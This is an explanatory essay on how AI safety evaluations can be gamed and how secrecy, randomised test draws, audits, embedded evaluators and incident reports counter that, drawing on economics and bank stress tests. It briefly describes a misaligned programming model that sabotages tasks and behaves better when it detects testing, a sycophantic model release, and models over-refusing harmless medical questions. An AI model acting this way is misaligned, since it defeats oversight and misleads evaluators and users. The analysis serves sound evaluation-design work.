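Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine drivers £200 for each of those miles on which they speed. If drivers don't know where the police are, each mile of speeding costs them £20 in fines on average. A driver who gains £10 a mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, while one who gains £30 a mile will speed the whole way. If the police announce their positions, both drivers will slow down for those 10 miles and speed on the other 90.

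Under secrecy, one driver therefore drives 90 more miles safely and the other drives 10 fewer. In an exam, the miles correspond to topics, and a pupil saves some effort by skipping a topic. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard, but that a vaguer standard works better for more able pupils.

By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator that can test for only a few dangers and impose only a mild penalty may achieve more by publishing its test, because developers will at least address the dangers it covers. Secrecy works better when developers have a lot to lose from a bad result, or when addressing one more danger takes them little extra effort.

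An evaluator can also publish the list of tests but hide how much each one counts. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover. Bevan and Hood suggested in 2004 that the NHS should assess hospitals less predictably for the same reason.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it is worth hiding from agents how their work will be rewarded. In their version of the multitask model, only the agent knows which of two tasks is easier. If the principal publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, some agents will put all their effort into the easier one. Letting agents choose between several sets of rates doesn't solve this. The principal can instead promise to pick at random which task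 earns the higher rate, and to tell the agent only after the work is done.

Suppose the agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and only the task picked by the draw earns anything. Spending all 10 hours on one task earns either 10 or 0, while spending five on each earns 5 for certain. Both choices earn the same on average, so an agent who dislikes risk will split the time unless one task is much easier.

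But the agent will want more pay for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme does better than the hidden one in any of these situations:

- the agent knows no more than the principal about which task is easier
- the agent doesn't mind risk enough to work on both tasks
- the principal can accept poor results on one task in return for good results on the other

AI safety tests probably avoid two of the three. Developers know more than evaluators about which faults are easy to fix, and a model that is safe on hacking but dangerous on biology isn't safe to release. Attitudes to risk are harder to judge. A company has reason to fear a bad draw if it must wait a year for another attempt, but not if it can try again next week. With two equally likely draws, a company allowed three attempts has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting the one it wants at least once, so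 random weights need a limit on retakes.

The ranking of American law schools illustrates why evaluators are tempted to hide their weights. U.S. News magazine published its formula, which gave 40 per cent to reputation and 25 per cent to selectivity. According to Ederer and colleagues, some schools cut their full-time intake to raise its median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its method. This is good evidence that schools exploit a published formula, but it doesn't show that hiding the formula makes them behave better.

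### Drawing the questions at random

Truong and colleagues apply the same idea to AI benchmarks. Their model is a game in three steps.

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose the tasks.
2. The developer, knowing these rules, decides which model to release.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

Society cares about the model's average performance on all tasks, weighted by their importance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others.

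Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks that leaves something out, the developer's best choice will differ from society's under some possible set of tasks and weights. They do this by supposing that a missing task matters a great deal and that a different model would do it best. This shows that a fixed published test can fail, but not how often real tests do. If work on the listed tasks also improves performance on the missing ones, leaving them out may do no harm.

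Drawing tests at random changes what the developer works on. Suppose there are four equally important dangers, the evaluator has tests for two of them, and the developer has 8 units of effort. Let safety against each danger be the square root of the effort spent on it. If the developer knows which two tests exist, it spends 4 units on each, for a total safety of 2 + 2 = 4. If it thinks any of the four dangers might be tested, it spends 2 units on each, and the total rises to about 5.7.

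Safety against the two dangers that have tests falls from 2 to 1.4, so the published scores would get worse even though the model was safer overall. The benefit also depends entirely on the developer mistakenly believing that the evaluator might test all four. A developer that correctly guessed which two have tests would behave exactly as it did under the published test. Neither scheme encourages work on a danger nobody has thought of.

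The developer's guesses improve as it sees more tests. Truong and colleagues derive a ceiling on the resulting loss to society:

loss ≤ 4B × m / (m + F)

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, m is the number of tasks revealed so far, and F is the total number of tasks. The table gives the ceiling when F is 1,000.

| Round | Ceiling, 50 tasks revealed a round | Ceiling, 10 tasks revealed a round |
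|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19B | 0.04B |
| 3 | 0.52B | 0.12B |
| 6 | 0.92B | 0.23B |
| 7 | 1.04B | 0.26B |
| 20 | 2.00B | 0.67B |

The loss is an average of score differences, each at most B, so it can't exceed B either. With 50 tasks a round, the formula therefore stops being informative by the seventh round. The true loss could still be tiny then, because the formula gives only a maximum.

The ceiling also depends on how firmly the developer holds its initial beliefs about the test. The proof gives those beliefs as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks, so 50 new tasks hardly change them. But the theorem as written gives them the weight of a single task, which would make the ceiling 3.9B after one round, and useless from the start. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs can be hard to measure, so nobody can use the formula to decide how long a real test will stay useful.

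Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score less reliable. If a model's results on individual tasks typically vary by 30 points around its average, a score based on 50 randomly drawn tasks will typically be off by about 4 points, and one based on 10 tasks by about 9, which could easily decide whether the model passes.

Evaluators can also keep adding the kinds of task they have missed. In a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to a large multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its gaps, but rose and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. However, the simulated developer was a mathematical optimiser, and real companies may be slower to specialise.

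### Secrecy and accountability in bank stress tests

Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help set how much capital each bank must hold, and holding more leaves less money for lending or for shareholders. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed that unemployment would rise to 10 per cent and house prices would fall by about 30 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

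For years the Fed published its scenarios but kept many details of its models secret. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this in a 2016 speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). He said that with full disclosure, banks could "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a blog post from the same year, argued that more openness would make the tests much less effective and another crisis more likely.

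Guynn, in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, replies that much so-called gaming looks the same as compliance. He gives the example of a road where the speed limit is 75 and most cars travel at 74.9. The drivers are obeying the limit, because it applies directly to what the police care about. But a bank that moves its risks to wherever the model underestimates them improves its score without reducing the danger. Guynn finds this narrower worry more persuasive, but not strong enough to justify secrecy.

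Secrecy can also discourage useful work. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that a bank may avoid investments that would benefit society because it fears failing a test it can't predict. Suppose a bank could earn $10 million from a set of sound loans, but sees a 30 per cent chance that the secret model will rate them badly, in which case it would lose $30 million instead of earning $10 million. On average it would lose $2 million, so it doesn't lend.

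The regulator could fix this by making the test easier, but Leitner and Williams find that revealing something about the model can still be better, for example when capital shortfalls do little damage. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they find that full secrecy is the wrong choice if the regulator is unsure enough about the banks it is testing.

A hidden AI safety test could have a similar drawback. A developer that doesn't know which medical questions the evaluator considers harmful might train its model to refuse harmless ones. The evaluator can reduce this risk by announcing that the hidden test also penalises needless refusals.

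In December 2024, several banking and business associations sued the Fed. In a joint statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they said that the way the Fed ran its stress test broke administrative law and denied banks due process. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed proposed on 24 October 2025 to publish its models and to invite public comment on important changes to them and on each year's scenarios. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that banks welcomed the plan and critics feared it would invite gaming.

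In February 2026 the Fed froze existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could correct its models in response to comments. It adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one (Kyle Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years to make capital requirements less volatile. It is too early to know whether banks will use the published models to hide risks.

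The banks' complaint about fairness would also apply to AI if a government based release decisions on a secret test. A developer that failed could reasonably ask why, and the public would have to trust that the test was any good. The evaluator could compromise, as school exam boards do, by publishing the syllabus, the marking rules and old papers but keeping the next set of questions secret. That would make answers harder to memorise and still let outsiders criticise the test, but developers could also see from the syllabus which dangers they could ignore without failing.

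### Replacing and broadening tests

New questions protect a test against memorised answers, but they don't stop developers from concentrating on the kinds of question it contains. LiveBench, a benchmark updated monthly from recent information, mainly addresses memorisation. To reduce neglect, the evaluator has to add new kinds of task, as IIHS did when it began crash-testing the passenger's side of cars.

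This is slow and expensive. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year. For safety questions, people must also agree on what counts as harm. One benchmark creator whom Li and colleagues interviewed had to hold repeated training sessions and several rounds of marking because even psychiatrists disagreed about which answers would harm a patient. Many creators leave out questions that experts disagree on. This makes scores more consistent but gives developers no reason to work on borderline cases.

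A test can also go out of date without any gaming. Li and colleagues cite research on hate speech, whose vocabulary and targets change too quickly for a fixed set of examples to stay current. They point out that the field has no agreed rules for revising or retiring a benchmark, whereas software developers routinely warn users when a product is no longer fit for use.

Replacing a test makes it harder to see whether models are getting safer. If last year's model scored 80 on the old version and this year's model scores 70 on the new one, either the model got worse or the test got harder. The evaluator can find out by running both models on both versions. If last year's model scores 68 on the new version, the test got harder and this year's model is slightly ahead.

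However, a conversion factor based on a few models won't suit every model. If two models both scored 80 on the old version, but one scores 70 on the new version and the other scores 50, the one that scored 50 may have been tuned to the old questions, or it may be worse at something the old version left out. Either way, an evaluator who kept using the old version would have missed the difference.

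Rotating tests, so that each one counts only in some years, would let an evaluator cover more dangers for the same money. But if people expect a test to stay out of use, they may drop whatever is easy to drop. In the British doctors' scheme, recorded performance often fell after payments stopped, though this was probably in part because doctors recorded less of the care they gave.

Rotating tests at random should work better than following a fixed timetable. If an evaluator draws three of its ten tests each year, every test has a 30 per cent chance of counting, so a developer can't safely ignore any of them. With a published timetable, it could ignore seven each year. The doctors' evidence supports this only indirectly, because the scheme withdrew those payments permanently rather than rotating them. A released model also keeps its training when a test is dropped, so the main risk is that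 the company will leave that training out of its next model.

### Smaller rewards and overall judgement

In the multitask model, a smaller bonus for one task pulls less effort away from the others. Release decisions can also attach smaller rewards to test results. A company has less reason to hide a bad result if it might only delay access to one ability or require extra safeguards, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, rather than block the whole model.

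But a smaller reward can remove the real improvement and leave the gaming. In the fuel example, tuning a car to the test cost €10 per gram of CO2 and improving the engine cost €50. If the carmaker gains €60 per gram, it will do both. If the reward falls to €30, it will only tune. The easiest tricks are the last to disappear, which may be why modest prizes in Kenya still led teachers to get more pupils into the exam hall. A smaller reward therefore works better against effort diversion than against easy gaming, which calls for a test that is harder to game.

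Evaluators can use overall judgement instead of a fixed formula. Ederer and colleagues say that letting the principal choose the weights after seeing the results encourages balanced effort in much the same way as a random draw. They also cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards are harder to exploit than precise rules. For example, a tax adviser can design a scheme around an exact definition more easily than around a general ban on artificial arrangements, because the adviser can't be sure how a judge will apply the ban.

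This works in court because the judge has no stake in the result. When a company judges its own model, its managers hope for a particular result, and discretion makes it easier for them to reach it. OpenAI used its judgement when it launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though some testers were uneasy about it.

Before it runs the tests, a company could write down which results would stop the release. This would limit the favouritism and keep some of the flexibility. Its leaders could still decide otherwise, but they would have to record why, and an auditor could compare the two documents. The thresholds would have to be specific enough that a system could clearly fail them, because an auditor couldn't check a decision against a promise to consider all the evidence. An independent panel would be a stronger safeguard if it saw all the results and could delay the release.

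### Outside checks before and after release

Held-out tests, audits, evaluators inside the company and incident reports detect different problems. Who pays for them varies, so the table gives likely arrangements.

| Check | Likely payer | Who sees the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | a government, a charity or the developer | the evaluator, then the developer and perhaps the public | dangers outside the test, and models that behave better when tested |
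| Outside audit | usually the company under audit | the company, and a regulator if the law requires it | bad tests that the company ran honestly |
| Embedded evaluators | the company or an outside funder | the evaluators, and others only if the contract allows | whatever the company keeps from them |
| Incident reports | the company or a regulator | whoever runs the reporting system | harm that nobody notices or reports |

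A held-out test is the most direct check for gaming, because a gain that comes from tuning to familiar questions should shrink on unfamiliar ones. Chicago's supervised retests exposed cheating in a similar way. With AI, however, an evaluator without its own copy of the model usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers. It then has to either trust the developer not to store them or use each question only once.

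More test questions don't help if the model can tell it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming model that has an even chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, it would sabotage 1 per cent of its tasks. Once the model passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

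Auditors can look for problems that no test score reveals, such as the errors in NHS waiting-time data or a company's reporting only the best of several versions it tried. Random checks are cheap, but Lazear's arithmetic shows that they need large penalties. If hiding a bad result is worth $100 million to a company and auditors examine one result in 20, only a fine above $2 billion would deter it by itself. For a few very valuable release decisions, auditing every one makes more sense.

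Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor that depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs crash tests in the US. This is a better arrangement because insurers pay out less when fewer people are hurt. Once Illinois requires AI audits, their value will depend largely on whether auditors can refuse to approve a company without losing its business.

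Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within the company for a longer period. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having them and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. In principle, they could see what a published model card leaves out, including abandoned tests, disagreements among staff and the time spent on safety work that no test measures. Seeing how that time is spent would be the first real chance to look for effort diversion inside an AI company.

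Evaluators' independence depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or who can be dismissed at will, can warn its managers but not the public. Evaluators who work alongside the same colleagues for years may also come to share their view of which risks are acceptable. Fixed-length appointments and a right to report directly to a regulator would help with both problems.

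All these checks use samples that are small compared with real use. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A million real conversations will contain about 100 cases. Monitoring after release can catch these, but only after people have been harmed, so it suits frequent, limited harms much better than a single catastrophe.

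Truong and colleagues suggest using incident reports to correct the test. They assume that users meet all kinds of task and are more likely to complain about worse failures, so the evaluator can use complaints to find the largest gaps. This seems reasonable when a model deletes someone's files. But a user whom the model flatters may be delighted with it, and someone who gets help with a weapon won't complain. Searching companies' usage records could find some of these cases, but would reduce users' privacy.

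The number of incidents can itself become a rewarded metric. An AI company could lower its incident count by making reports harder to file, much as American police left complaints unrecorded. A regulator can reduce this temptation by punishing concealment more heavily than incidents, and by collecting reports directly from users and other companies.
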